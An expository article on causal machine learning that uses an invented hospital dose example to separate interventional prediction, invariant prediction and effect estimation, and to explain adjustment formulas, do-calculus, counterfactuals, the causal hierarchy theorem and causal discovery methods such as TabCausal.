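# Three goals called causal in machine learning: predicting the effects of actions, predicting reliably under distribution shift, and estimating causal effects

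## Three questions that can be asked of the same data

Causal machine learning combines machine learning with causal inference. A machine learning system learns patterns from past examples and uses them to predict new cases. Causal inference is the study of what happens when someone intervenes, such as by prescribing a drug or raising a price. A pattern that is useful for prediction can be useless for making a decision. Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell (2026), in *Causal Foundation Models*, repeat a well-known illustration that European regions with more storks also tend to have higher human birth rates. A count of storks can therefore be used to predict births fairly well, but importing storks would not increase births.

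Researchers who describe their work as causal have three different goals. Some want to predict the result of an action, some want predictions that stay accurate when circumstances change, and some want to measure the size of one particular effect, with machine learning as the statistical tool. The vocabulary and much of the mathematics overlap, so it is easy to mistake success at one goal for success at another. A small invented example helps to distinguish them.

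### The dose example

A hospital keeps records of patients who took a certain drug. For each patient it has four numbers: the severity of the illness on arrival (C), the dose (T), the recovery (Y) and a laboratory reading from some time afterwards (S). Each number is relative to the hospital's average, so a dose of −1 means one unit below the usual dose. Suppose that the following equations generate the numbers:

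- Severity: C = U_C
- Dose: T = C + U_T
- Recovery: Y = T − 2C + U_Y
- Lab reading: S = Y + U_S

The U terms are noise, meaning everything else that affects each variable. They are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. In words, doctors give more of the drug to sicker patients, with some variation unrelated to severity. Each unit of the drug raises recovery by one unit, each unit of severity lowers it by two, and the lab reading is recovery plus measurement error.

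The head of the ward might use these records to ask what will happen to recovery if the doctors raise the dose. A software developer might ask which rule for predicting recovery will still work at another hospital. A drug regulator might ask how large the effect of the dose is and how certain that estimate is. All three can see only the records, not the equations.

### Seeing a dose and setting a dose

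The four equations form a structural causal model, which has one equation per variable. Each equation computes its variable from a noise term and the variable's direct causes, called its parents. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues base their survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022, revised May 2026) mainly on models of this kind. Here severity has no parents, dose has one parent (severity), recovery has two (dose and severity), and the lab reading has one (recovery). The causal graph has an arrow from each parent to its effect: C → T, C → Y, T → Y and Y → S.

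The equation for recovery looks like an ordinary regression formula. According to Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, it is structural because the equations also define what would happen if someone removed or replaced some of them. Replacing one is an intervention. The notation do(T = t) means that someone sets the dose to t from outside, which replaces the equation T = C + U_T with T = t and leaves the other three unchanged. In the graph, the arrow from severity to dose disappears because severity no longer affects the dose.

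The assumption that the other lines stay the same, which Wang and colleagues call autonomy, can fail. A treatment may change how patients behave or report their symptoms, in which case the equation for recovery changes once someone starts to control the dose.

The ward head's question now has a definite answer, and it is not the one in the records. Take the patients who happened to receive a dose of t. How ill were they, on average? Their dose is the sum of two terms, C and U_T, which are independent and have the same distribution, so on average each accounts for half of the total: E[C | T = t] = t/2. (E stands for the mean, and the vertical bar means "among cases where".) Putting this into the equation for recovery gives

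E[Y | T = t] = t − 2 × (t/2) = 0.

The mean recovery is 0 at every dose. A plot of recovery against dose shows points scattered around a flat line with no visible pattern, so the drug appears to do nothing.

Now let someone set the dose. Every patient receives t, whatever the severity, so the average severity is 0 at every dose:

E[Y | do(T = t)] = t − 2 × 0 = t.

One more unit of the drug brings one more unit of recovery. The slope is 0 in the records and 1 under intervention.

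| Dose | Average severity of patients who received it | Their average recovery | Average recovery if everyone received it |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The third column comes from the observational distribution, which describes what one sees when nobody interferes, and the last column comes from the interventional distribution, which describes what one would see after the action. The two distributions differ in variance as well as in mean. Recovery has a variance of 3 among patients whose doctors chose the same dose for them, and a variance of 5 when that dose is enforced for everyone, because patients given the same dose by doctors are more alike in severity than patients under a blanket rule.

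The two differ because severity is a confounder, a variable that influences both the treatment and the outcome. Feuerriegel, Frauen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Causal machine learning for predicting treatment outcomes* that in health records, sicker patients are likely to have had more aggressive treatment. They also warn that an analysis that misses a confounder can get even the sign of an effect wrong. In the dose example, if each unit of severity reduced recovery by three units instead of two, the slope in the records would be −0.5, and a drug that helps every patient would look harmful.

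The opposite error occurs with the lab reading, S, which predicts recovery well but does not affect it. In the records, a reading one unit higher goes with 0.75 units more recovery, but overwriting the reading with a better number would not change recovery. Kaddour and colleagues give the example of an espresso machine's pressure gauge, whose needle indicates the boiler pressure. Forcing the needle to zero does not change that pressure. An analyst who ranked the variables by how well they predict recovery would therefore put the lab reading far above the dose, while anyone who wanted to change recovery would need the reverse order.

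The developer's question concerns a different kind of change, such as a move to a second hospital where doctors ignore severity when they choose a dose, so that T = U_T. The drug would work as it did before and only the prescribing habits would differ, but the slope of recovery on dose would now be 1. The rule "dose does not help predict recovery", correct at the first hospital, would be wrong at the second. The rule "predict T − 2C" would be correct at both. Researchers who work on invariance study why some rules stay correct after such a change and how to find them without knowing the equations.

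### Potential outcomes and the size of the effect

Many statisticians and most medical researchers use another notation for the same ideas. They write Y(t) for the recovery a patient would have at dose t, and they call these values, one for each possible dose, the patient's potential outcomes. In the dose example, Y(t) = t − 2C + U_Y. If a patient with severity C = 1 and noise U_Y = 0.5 received a dose of 2, the recorded recovery is Y(2) = 0.5. It would have been −0.5 at a dose of 1 and −1.5 at a dose of 0.

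Only Y(2) is ever recorded, because once a patient has had one dose, nobody can observe the outcome under another. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference, and because of it they work mostly with averages. The average treatment effect, or ATE, is the mean difference in outcome between treating everyone and treating no one, E[Y(1) − Y(0)]. The 1 and 0 originally stood for treated and untreated, but for a dose, 0 can stand for the usual amount and 1 for one unit more. In the dose example, the ATE is 1, and so is the effect for every patient, which would not happen with a real drug. For a treatment with many levels, the curve of mean outcomes, E[Y(t)] for every t, gives a fuller answer. Here that curve is a straight line with a slope of 1.

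Stith and colleagues show that the two notations agree if the observed outcome always equals the potential outcome for the treatment actually given. The distribution of Y under do(T = t) is then the distribution of Y(t). Whichever notation is used, computing the causal quantity from the records requires identification, which means showing that the available kind of data, together with stated assumptions, is enough to do so.

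The regulator also asked how sure one can be, but a confidence interval accounts for sampling variation, not for a missing confounder. Suppose the dose example has 400 patients. An analyst who regresses recovery on dose alone will typically report a slope near 0, with a 95% confidence interval of about −0.12 to 0.12. (A 95% interval comes from a procedure that, over many repeated samples, captures its target 95% of the time.) An analyst who includes severity will report a slope near 1, with an interval of about 0.9 to 1.1. Both intervals are narrow and arithmetically correct, but the regression without severity estimates an association, not the effect of the dose. With 40,000 patients, the intervals would be a tenth as wide, and the analyst who omitted severity would be even more confident, wrongly, that the drug is useless.

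### Three goals, and other ways to divide the field

Chaibub Neto (2020) roughly divides existing work in the field into three classes, which correspond to the ward head, the developer and the regulator. The division is background for his own method in *Towards causality-aware predictions in static anticausal machine learning tasks*.

The first goal, interventional prediction, is to predict the consequences of actions, policies and interventions in order to improve decisions. Chaibub Neto notes that its methods apply only where the treatment is among the model's inputs, so that the model predicts from cause to effect. The second goal, invariant prediction, is to find predictions that remain stable when the data change between training and use. Many of its methods compare several training sets, from different places or periods, to learn what stays the same. The third goal, effect estimation,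 is to estimate the size of a causal effect. Researchers with this goal use machine learning only to improve the estimate, for example by modeling each patient's chance of receiving the treatment.

Chaibub Neto's own method is closest to invariant prediction. It deals with tasks in which the outcome influences the inputs, as recovery influences the lab reading, and it removes the part of the inputs that comes from known confounders. He describes the division in a few sentences of a workshop paper and doesn't argue that it is complete. The division is useful because it sorts research by the result the researcher wants.

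He calls the "what if" questions of interventional prediction counterfactual, and his example looks backward, asking "what if I had treated this patient differently?" Wang and colleagues separate counterfactual questions from interventional ones, and they borrow an example of a bet to show why. Someone offers you $10,000 for calling a coin flip correctly, and you say heads and lose. On average, a policy of saying heads wins as much as a policy of saying tails, so the interventional effect is zero. But given that you said heads and lost, saying tails would have won you $10,000. The two kinds of question also have different answers in the dose example. For a new patient with severity 1, the kind of case interventional prediction mostly concerns, the predicted recovery at a dose of 3 is 1. For the patient described earlier, who also has severity 1, recovery at that dose would have been 1.5,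 because we can infer from the record that this patient's noise term was 0.5.

Kaddour and colleagues divide the field differently. They define causal machine learning as methods that represent the process behind the data as a causal model, and they sort the work into five groups: supervised learning, generative modeling, explanations, fairness and reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by acting and receiving rewards). Invariant prediction falls under supervised learning. Predicting the effects of actions appears in several groups, most plainly in reinforcement learning. Effect estimation falls outside the five groups, and they say in an early footnote that it is not the survey's focus. In a late chapter on related work, they describe it as research that uses machine learning to answer causal questions, rather than using causal ideas to improve machine learning.

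Feuerriegel and colleagues, writing for doctors, use "causal machine learning" to mean the branch that estimates causal quantities such as the ATE or predicts potential outcomes. This is almost exactly the part that Kaddour and colleagues leave out, and Feuerriegel and colleagues refer readers to the Kaddour survey for other meanings of the term. Readers of the two papers could therefore agree that causal machine learning is promising while having almost entirely different methods in mind.

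Some papers also merge interventional and invariant prediction. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) compares types of model in a table with a single column for prediction under a distribution shift or an intervention. The entry is "yes" for causal models and "no" for purely statistical ones. Grouping the two is reasonable because an intervention changes the distribution of the data, and a change in the data can be seen as an intervention that nobody intended. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) defines "interventional accuracy" as a predictor's average error on data from after an intervention, and favors predictors whose performance is stable across a family of interventions. In the terms used here, this is a standard for invariant prediction, although the paper calls it interventional.

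Under the merger, a rule can score well without helping the ward head choose a dose. Consider the rule "predict that recovery equals the lab reading". Its average squared error is 1 at both hospitals and under any imposed dose, so it does very well by the standard of stable accuracy. But the reading exists only after the patient has recovered or failed to, so nobody can use it to choose a dose.

### Where interventional prediction ends and effect estimation begins

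An obvious objection to the threefold division is that interventional prediction and effect estimation are both about interventions. Anyone who can predict mean recovery under every dose can subtract one prediction from another to get the effect of changing the dose. Some classifications put the two together. *Mapping of machine learning approaches for description, prediction, and causal inference* divides the uses of machine learning into the three tasks in its title and places predicting what would happen in a different world under causal inference.

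The objection is mathematically correct. Subtracting a model's prediction without treatment from its prediction with treatment is a standard method, but *How to select predictive models for decision-making or causal inference* cautions that the result is a valid effect only if the analysis also meets the requirements of causal inference. A model of recovery that uses only the dose predicts 0 at every dose, so subtraction gives an estimated effect of 0 when the true effect is 1.

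In practice, researchers doing interventional prediction want a model that can predict the results of many different actions, including some that nobody has tried, while those estimating effects want an estimate of one quantity, chosen in advance, with a confidence interval.

We can use the full set of equations in the dose example to answer many questions. Suppose a vaccine made every patient arrive one unit less ill. Recovery would improve by one unit, because the milder illness would directly add two units and the lower doses doctors gave in response would take one away. Or suppose the hospital adopted a new policy of giving each patient a dose of exactly twice the severity. Recovery would then no longer depend on severity, and its variance would fall from 3 to 1. An ATE of 1, however precisely estimated, is not enough to answer either question, because both answers depend on how severity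 affects recovery, and the vaccine answer also depends on how doctors choose doses.

The wider model requires more assumptions. Wang and colleagues observe that researchers who work with potential outcomes typically assume the absence of hidden confounding for one specific effect, and they obtain only that effect. A structural model with independent noise terms requires assumptions about every equation in the system, but it identifies all the interventional effects in the model. Someone who needs only one effect has good reason to avoid the extra assumptions. Feuerriegel and colleagues also report that estimating a treatment effect is often easier than predicting the potential outcomes. In the dose example, this is because recovery at a given dose depends on the patient's severity, but the severity term cancels when we take the difference in recovery between two doses.

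Estimating causal effects overlaps with predicting the effects of actions. Researchers often estimate the conditional average treatment effect (CATE), which is the average effect among people who share given characteristics. Having a CATE for each type of patient can resemble having a model for making decisions. Some effect estimates also lack an interval. Feuerriegel and colleagues complain that many existing methods return only a point estimate, which they consider a serious limitation in medicine.

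One dosing study is close to the border between estimating causal effects and predicting the effects of actions. *Using causal machine learning and real world data to improve dose response* concerns secukinumab, a drug for psoriatic arthritis. It defines two potential outcomes for each patient, one under 300 mg and one under 150 mg, and estimates the CATE with double machine learning, a two-stage method of effect estimation. It then predicts how patients who had started on 150 mg would have done on 300 mg. This is a prediction about an action, and a doctor could use it as one. The study still counts as effect estimation by the working distinction, because everything in it serves one comparison between two doses fixed beforehand.

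## What must be known to predict the effect of an action

The ward head's answer, one unit of recovery per extra unit of dose, came from the equations, which nobody at the hospital can see. More realistically, the ward head has the records and knows which variables influence which, so has the causal graph but not its coefficients. The records and the graph together are enough to calculate the slope of 1.

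### From a graph to a prediction

The graph lets us write the joint distribution of the four variables as a product with one factor per variable, each conditional on that variable's parents:

P(c, t, y, s) = P(c) × P(t | c) × P(y | t, c) × P(s | y)

If setting the dose leaves the other mechanisms unchanged, we can delete the factor for the doctors' choice of dose, P(t | c), and keep the rest:

P(c, y, s | do(T = t)) = P(c) × P(y | t, c) × P(s | y)

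This is the truncated factorization. *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete* (Huang and Valtorta, 2012) gives the general form, in which we multiply the factors of all the variables that the intervention does not set and assign probability zero to any combination of values that contradicts the intervention. When the records contain every variable in the graph, we can estimate every factor on the right, so we can predict the result of any intervention on those variables.

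For recovery alone, we sum over the lab reading and severity (or integrate, since these variables are continuous):

P(y | do(T = t)) = Σ_c P(y | t, c) P(c)

This is the back-door formula, and using it is called adjusting for C. Among patients with dose t and severity c, the mean recovery in the records is t − 2c. Averaging this over the severities of all the patients, which have a mean of 0, gives t. The slope is therefore 1, which we found without needing an experiment or the equations.

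The ordinary conditional mean, E[Y | T = t], averages the same group means but weights them by P(c | t), the distribution of severity among patients who received dose t. The two slopes, 0 and 1, differ only because the weights differ.

Choosing what to adjust for requires the graph. A path is any chain of arrows joining two variables, whichever way the arrows point. Conditioning on a variable in the middle of a path blocks the path, unless two arrows meet head to head at that variable. A path with such a meeting point is already blocked, and conditioning on the meeting point or on one of its effects can open it. According to the back-door criterion, a set of variables is sufficient for adjustment if it contains no effect of the treatment and blocks every path that begins with an arrow into the treatment. In the dose example, the only such path is T ← C → Y, and conditioning on C blocks it.

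Adjusting for more variables can make the estimated effect less accurate. If an analyst regresses recovery on dose, severity and the lab reading, the coefficient on dose drops from 1 to 0.5, because the reading contains half of the information about the patient's recovery. Adjusting for a step between treatment and outcome causes a similar error. *Position: Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* (Mlodozeniec, Krueger and Turner, 2025) gives the example of a survey on aspirin and headaches that includes prostaglandin levels measured after the dose. Aspirin works largely by changing those levels, so an analysis that treats them as unaffected by the dose misses most of the drug's effect.

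The formula also needs assumptions that Stith and colleagues state in terms of potential outcomes. Among patients with the same severity, the dose must be unrelated to the potential outcomes (ignorability). Every dose must be possible at every severity (positivity). One patient's dose must not affect another's recovery, and "a dose of 2" must mean the same thing for everyone.

Positivity can fail even when the confounder is recorded. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) describes a clinic where physicians choose between treatments 0 and 1 by age. Patients' ages are spread evenly on a scale from 0 to 1. Everyone below 0.8 gets treatment 1, and everyone else gets treatment 0. Patients recover if they are younger than 0.4 under treatment 0, or younger than 0.4 − Δ under treatment 1. If Δ = 0.1, the records show that 37.5% of patients on treatment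 1 recover and none on treatment 0 do. Yet treatment 0 would cure 40% of patients if everyone received it, while treatment 1 would cure only 30%. The back-door formula would not work even if age were recorded, because it requires the recovery rate of patients younger than 0.8 on treatment 0, and there are no such patients.

### When severity is missing from the records

Suppose the hospital never recorded severity. The dose is C + U_T, with variance 2, and recovery is U_T − C + U_Y, with variance 3. Their covariance is 1 − 1 = 0. Both are sums of normal noise terms, so they are jointly normal, and jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent. Very different models would produce this same joint distribution of dose and recovery.

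| Model | Dose | Recovery | Variance of dose, variance of recovery, covariance | Effect of one more unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dose example | T = C + U_T | Y = T − 2C + U_Y | 2, 3, 0 | 1 |
| Useless drug | noise with variance 2 | separate noise with variance 3 | 2, 3, 0 | 0 |
| Harmful drug | T = C + U_T | Y = −T + 2C + U_Y | 2, 3, 0 | −1 |

(In the harmful-drug model, C would be something like hidden robustness, which leads doctors to give more and also helps the patient recover.)

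No amount of data can distinguish these three models, because they produce the same distribution. A better learning algorithm would not help, because the best possible predictor of recovery from dose is the same in all three. The lab reading does not distinguish them either, since it is recovery plus noise in each model.

Under the definition Huang and Valtorta use, an effect is identifiable from a graph if any two models with that graph and the same distribution of measured variables also give the same effect, provided every combination of values has nonzero probability. The useless-drug model fits the original graph with two coefficients set to zero, so the effect of the dose is not identifiable without measuring severity.

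Even complete records leave something to assume. Suppose that severity is measured after all, and consider this model:

- Recovery: Y = −C + noise with variance 2
- Dose: T = 1.5C + 0.5Y + noise with variance 0.5

This model reproduces the joint distribution of severity, dose and recovery exactly, but in it recovery determines the dose, so changing the dose has no effect on recovery. The ward head can reject it because the dose came before recovery, which the correlations don't show. Mlodozeniec and colleagues make the same point about their aspirin survey. There are six ways to fully connect severity, dose and headache duration with arrows and no loops. All six fit any data equally well, but they imply different results when someone sets the dose. Some methods learn part of a graph from data, but they also need assumptions.

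The design of an experiment provides the missing knowledge. If the hospital assigned doses by lottery, severity could not affect the dose, and regressing recovery on dose alone would give a slope of 1 even if no one had recorded severity.

### The front-door case

Sometimes an effect is identifiable although a confounder is hidden. Suppose the drug works only by raising its concentration in the blood, M, which the hospital measures:

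- Dose: T = C + U_T
- Concentration: M = 0.5T + U_M
- Recovery: Y = 2M − 2C + U_Y

Each unit of dose adds 0.5 to the concentration and each unit of concentration adds 2 to recovery, so the total effect is still 1. Severity is hidden, and the slope of recovery on dose is again 0.

Nothing confounds the effect of dose T on concentration M, because the only other path between them, T ← C → Y ← M, is blocked by the two arrows that meet at Y. Regressing M on T therefore gives the correct effect, 0.5.

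The effect of concentration on recovery takes more care. Sicker patients got higher doses and so have higher concentrations, and regressing Y on M alone gives 1.33. But the path responsible, M ← T ← C → Y, runs through the dose, which is in the records. Regressing Y on both M and T gives

E[Y | M, T] = 2M − T.

The coefficient on M is the correct 2. (The −1 on T is not an effect. It reflects the greater severity of patients on high doses.) Multiplying the two effects gives 0.5 × 2 = 1. Without assuming straight lines, the front-door formula is

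P(y | do(T = t)) = Σ_m P(m | t) Σ_t′ P(y | m, t′) P(t′),

where t′ runs over all the doses in the records.

This calculation requires new assumptions. It assumes that the dose affects recovery only through the concentration, and that no hidden variable confounds the concentration with either the dose or recovery, apart from severity acting through the dose. If the drug also worked by another route that added 0.3 units of recovery per unit of dose, the true effect would be 1.3, but the calculation would still give 1.

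### Do-calculus

Back-door and front-door adjustment can both be derived from do-calculus, a more general system that the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced in 1995. Do-calculus has three rules for rewriting expressions that contain do(). For any non-overlapping sets of variables X, Y, Z and W, each rule applies when X and W together block every path between Y and Z in a certain modified version of the graph. This condition is written Y ⊥ Z | X, W.

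- Rule 1, adding or dropping an observation: P(y | do(x), z, w) = P(y | do(x), w) if Y ⊥ Z | X, W after we delete all arrows into X. In words, we may ignore an observation that has no further bearing on the outcome.
- Rule 2, exchanging an action and an observation: P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), z, w) if Y ⊥ Z | X, W after we delete all arrows into X and all arrows out of Z. In words, seeing Z is as good as setting Z when the only open paths from Z to the outcome are those that start with an arrow out of Z.
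- Rule 3, adding or dropping an action: P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), w) if Y ⊥ Z | X, W after we delete all arrows into X, and then all arrows into those members of Z that are not causes, direct or indirect, of anything in W. In words, we may ignore an action that cannot affect the outcome.

The back-door formula takes one step of ordinary probability and two of these rules. Start by splitting the answer by severity:

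P(y | do(t)) = Σ_c P(y | do(t), c) P(c | do(t))

Setting the dose does not change how ill patients were on arrival, so rule 3 turns P(c | do(t)) into P(c). If we remove the arrow from dose to recovery, the only path left between them is T ← C → Y. Conditioning on C blocks this path, so rule 2 turns P(y | do(t), c) into P(y | t, c). The result no longer contains do(), so we can compute it from the records.

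Pearl proved that the rules never give a wrong answer when the graph is right. He also conjectured that they are sufficient, meaning that if an effect is identifiable from the graph and the observational distribution, some sequence of the rules and ordinary probability steps leads to a formula without do(). Huang and Valtorta proved this in 2006, as did Shpitser and Pearl independently. Huang and Valtorta already had an algorithm that finds a formula whenever one exists, and they showed that each of its steps follows from the rules. They also showed that rule 1 follows from the other two. When the algorithm fails, as it does for the dose example with severity hidden, predicting the effect requires more data or further assumptions.

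The proofs assume that the graph is correct, and they cover only certain kinds of available data. In *On the Incompleteness of do-calculus for Universal Identifiability*, Kivva, Novik and Kiyavash (2026) gave what they believe is the first general definition of completeness for do-calculus. They confirmed the classical results under this definition but also found a problem where completeness fails. In their counterexample, X and Z share a hidden cause, X affects W, and Z affects V. The available data come from three surveys, which record only the pairs (X, Z), (X, V) and (Z, W). Together the surveys determine the joint distribution of W and V, but no sequence of do-calculus rules can derive it.

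One version of the example shows why. All four variables are either 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the correlation between W and V is

corr(X, V) × corr(Z, W) / corr(X, Z).

If X and Z are uncorrelated, the formula gives 0/0, although the true correlation is then 0. Do-calculus with ordinary probability steps can only produce a single formula built from addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and Kivva and colleagues prove that no such formula works for every model. An analyst can still get the answer by solving a set of linear equations. The 2006 results still hold for someone with a single data set and a graph, but analysts who combine partial data sets may need other tools.

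### What would have happened to this patient

Counterfactual questions require still more knowledge. Suppose a patient with severity 1 received a dose of 1 and had a recovery of 0, and we want to know what the recovery would have been at a dose of 2. With a structural causal model, we can calculate this in three steps.

1. Abduction: infer the noise from the record. Since Y = T − 2C + U_Y, we have 0 = 1 − 2 + U_Y, so U_Y = 1.
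2. Action: replace the equation for the dose with T = 2.
3. Prediction: solve the equations with the inferred noise. Y = 2 − 2 + 1 = 1.

The patient would have had a recovery of 1.

The calculation used the exact form of the recovery equation, which no experiment can confirm. Suppose that U_Y is a trait that helps patients at doses up to 1 and hurts them at higher doses, so that above 1 the equation is Y = T − 2C − U_Y. The noise is symmetric around 0, so flipping its sign changes neither the records nor the results of any experiment. But our patient, with U_Y = 1, would now have had a recovery of 2 − 2 − 1 = −1 at the higher dose. The original model implies that the higher dose would have given this patient a better result, while the new model implies a worse one. Mlodozeniec and colleagues construct two aspirin models that differ in the same way. A short note, *3 layer causal hierarchy*,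 therefore holds that only people who have structural equations or know some of their properties can compute counterfactuals.

*A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) gives an even simpler example. A treatment X and an outcome Y are each 0 or 1. X is set by a coin flip, and Y is 1 exactly when X matches a second, hidden coin flip. Half the people have Y = 1 whether X is set to 0 or 1, so a perfect trial would find no effect. Yet the treatment affects every person, helping half of them and harming the other half. A treatment that had no effect on anyone would give the same trial results.

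### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* that these examples are the normal case. They sort questions into three layers: associational (what does seeing X tell us about Y?), interventional (what happens to Y if we do X?) and counterfactual (what would Y have been, given what actually happened?). With a full structural causal model, one can answer the questions in all three layers. The theorem concerns someone who has the answers from only one layer.

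A layer "collapses" into the one below if the answers to the lower layer's questions determine the answers to all of the higher layer's questions. By the theorem, a structural model picked at random has zero probability of containing a collapse. Observational data are therefore almost never enough to answer every interventional question, and complete experimental data are almost never enough to answer every counterfactual one. Bareinboim and colleagues add that more data or computing time cannot change this.

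Causal inference from observational data is still possible, because the theorem covers only data on their own, and the back-door calculation used data plus a graph. Even without a graph, some questions may be answerable, since the theorem guarantees only that not all of them are. *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy* shows, for a known graph, which interventional questions can be answered from observational data and which counterfactual questions can be answered from experiments.

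Ibeling and Icard showed that, for the step from experiments to counterfactuals, data can't in general verify that we are in one of the exceptional cases. A hypothesis is statistically verifiable, roughly, if enough data would eventually confirm it whenever it is true. They proved that no assumption strong enough to justify counterfactual conclusions from experiments in general is statistically verifiable, even if we know the order in time of all the variables.

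### Does causal inference need its own notation?

Pearl has argued for decades that probability theory, like data, is not enough to answer causal questions, and that they need a language of their own. The statistician Andrew Gelman objected in his review *"The Book of Why" by Pearl and Mackenzie* (2019) that Pearl and his colleagues take statistical problems and complicate them "by wrapping them in a causal structure". He also doubted that the do-operator makes sense as a general construct.

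Mlodozeniec and colleagues side with Gelman on necessity, though not on usefulness. Their argument has four premises.

1. A causal question involves two settings: the one that produced the data and the one in which somebody acts.
2. The variables in both settings are ordinary random variables, so an analyst can write down a single joint distribution that covers them all and includes the assumptions about how the settings are related.
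3. Given a joint distribution, the rules of probability yield anything we want to know about the second setting, conditional on data from the first.
4. The do-operator is a rule for constructing the second setting's distribution from a graph of the first. Do-calculus follows from that rule and from probability theory, so both are shorthand.

Probabilistic modeling is therefore sufficient for causal inference. In the dose example, the analyst would add starred copies of the variables for the ward where someone sets the dose. C* has the same distribution as C, and T* equals t whatever C* is. Recovery Y* has the same distribution given T* and C* as Y has given T and C. The mean of Y* is then t, calculated with the same sum as in the back-door formula but without do(). For counterfactuals, the two settings also share variables specific to the individual patient.

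The argument holds, but it depends mostly on premise 2. The three statements about the starred variables replace the graph and the assumption of unchanged mechanisms, and none of them comes from the records. An analyst who forgot about severity would write that Y* given T* has the same distribution as Y given T, and would conclude that the drug does nothing.

Defenders of causal notation can therefore reply that the same assumptions are still needed. Wang and colleagues define causal inference partly by its need for assumptions beyond those of associational analysis, and a joint distribution over two settings contains such assumptions. Because it contains them, the argument does not conflict with the hierarchy theorem, which applies when only the distribution of the first setting is known.

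Mlodozeniec and colleagues accept most of this. They warn about hidden confounders and agree that no general method derives the distribution under intervention from the observed one. They think the disagreement is mostly about the word "statistical", which Pearl uses only for properties of the observed distribution and many statisticians use far more broadly. Gelman insists that causal identification is necessary for causal inference.

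The remaining disagreement is about convenience, and both sides have reasonable arguments. Writing out both settings makes it easy to combine trial data with observational data, and lets the analyst decide which noise terms should keep their actual values in a counterfactual. For example, if part of U_Y came from differences in content between tablets, a different tablet would have had a different error, but the standard three-step calculation keeps all the noise unchanged.

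The graph and do-calculus are better suited to checking whether an effect is identifiable when some variables are hidden. In an interview, Pearl (2022) described this step as what is new about causal thinking, and the estimation that follows as ordinary statistics. A Bayesian analyst can skip the step and still get an answer, but the answer may depend only on the prior. If severity is unrecorded, an analyst who starts by considering the helpful, useless and harmful drugs equally likely will still consider them equally likely after seeing data from a million patients.

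## Learning a causal model and testing it on new interventions

The ward head could calculate the effect of the dose because the graph was known, but often it is not. A biologist who measures thousands of genes does not know which genes regulate which others, and a robot's camera records pixels, not variables such as dose and severity. Researchers then have to learn the causal model from data, or learn enough of it to act well. The most direct test is to carry out an intervention that was not used to learn the model and compare the outcome with the prediction.

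### Graphs that fit the same data

Causal discovery means inferring the graph from data. Two variables are enough to show the difficulty. Let X and Y stand for any two measurements, and compare two models with normal noise:

- X causes Y: X is noise with variance 1, and Y = X + noise with variance 1.
- Y causes X: Y is noise with variance 2, and X = 0.5Y + noise with variance 0.5.

In both models X has variance 1, Y has variance 2 and their covariance is 1. Since X and Y are jointly normal, the two joint distributions are identical. But if someone sets X to 1, the mean of Y becomes 1 in the first model and stays at 0 in the second.

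With more variables, the data rule out some graphs. In the dose example, the lab reading is independent of dose and severity among patients with the same recovery, and many graphs do not imply this. Graphs that imply exactly the same independences form a Markov equivalence class. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *TabCausal* that observational data generally identify only this class unless the analyst adds assumptions about the equations or the noise.

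Graphs in the same class can still imply very different effects. If each unit of severity lowered recovery by three units instead of two, the class would contain eight graphs. One more unit of the drug would raise mean recovery by 1 under the true graph, lower it by 0.5 under two others, and have no effect under the remaining five.

Even finding the class requires assuming faithfulness, which means that variables are independent only where the graph implies it, never because two influences happen to cancel. The original dose example violates this assumption because the benefit of the drug and the harm of severity cancel exactly. The PC algorithm, a classic method, deletes the arrow between any two variables that test as independent, so it would delete the one between dose and recovery. But dose and recovery are related among equally ill patients, a pattern that normally occurs when two variables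 both cause a third. The algorithm would therefore output a graph in which dose and recovery both cause severity. Exact cancellation is unusual, but in a modest sample a near-cancellation can produce the same error.

Non-normal noise can make it possible to identify the causal direction. Suppose Y = X + U still holds, but X and U are each 1 or −1, decided by separate coin flips, so that Y is −2, 0 or 2. The backward model is X = 0.5Y plus noise. This noise is always 0 when Y is 2 or −2, but it is 1 or −1 when Y is 0. Because the noise depends on Y, no backward linear model with independent noise fits. The LiNGAM method uses this asymmetry, which disappears when the noise is normal, to orient arrows in linear models.

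An experiment can distinguish the two models under any noise distribution, by setting X at random and checking whether Y changes with X.

### Discovery by a pretrained network

Older discovery methods start afresh on each data set, testing independences or searching for the graph with the best score. Li and colleagues instead trained one network, TabCausal, on simulated problems. At each training step, a generator draws a random graph, equations, noise, number of variables and sample size, and produces a table of data. Some tables also contain rows from simulated interventions, with a mark on each value that an intervention set. The network estimates the probability of an arrow for every ordered pair of variables, and training pushes these estimates towards the true graph. Given a new table, it returns a graph in a single pass without further training. (The pretrained effect estimators that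 Stith and colleagues describe work similarly but return an effect, not a graph.)

The main simulated test used graphs of 5, 10 and 20 variables. Each method received either 1,000 observational rows or 800 observational and 200 interventional rows. The table gives the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted arrows that are correct with the share of true arrows found. A perfect score is 1.

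| Test data | TabCausal, observational | Best other method | TabCausal, with interventions | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Simulated, with realistic named variables | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Real (13 data sets, 7 with interventions) | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.29 |

Interventions helped a great deal, as the theory predicts. But TabCausal's F1 fell from 0.95 on simulated data to 0.42 on real data, and even the lower figure overstates how useful the model would be to the ward head. Another measure, the structural intervention distance, counts the pairs of variables for which the learned graph implies a wrong interventional distribution. On the real data with interventions, TabCausal averaged 147 such pairs. A rival method, NoDAGS, averaged 85 although its F1 was only 0.02, probably because a graph with few arrows is automatically right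 about all the pairs with no effect. TabCausal also does not account for hidden confounders or feedback loops, so it could not help a hospital that never recorded severity.

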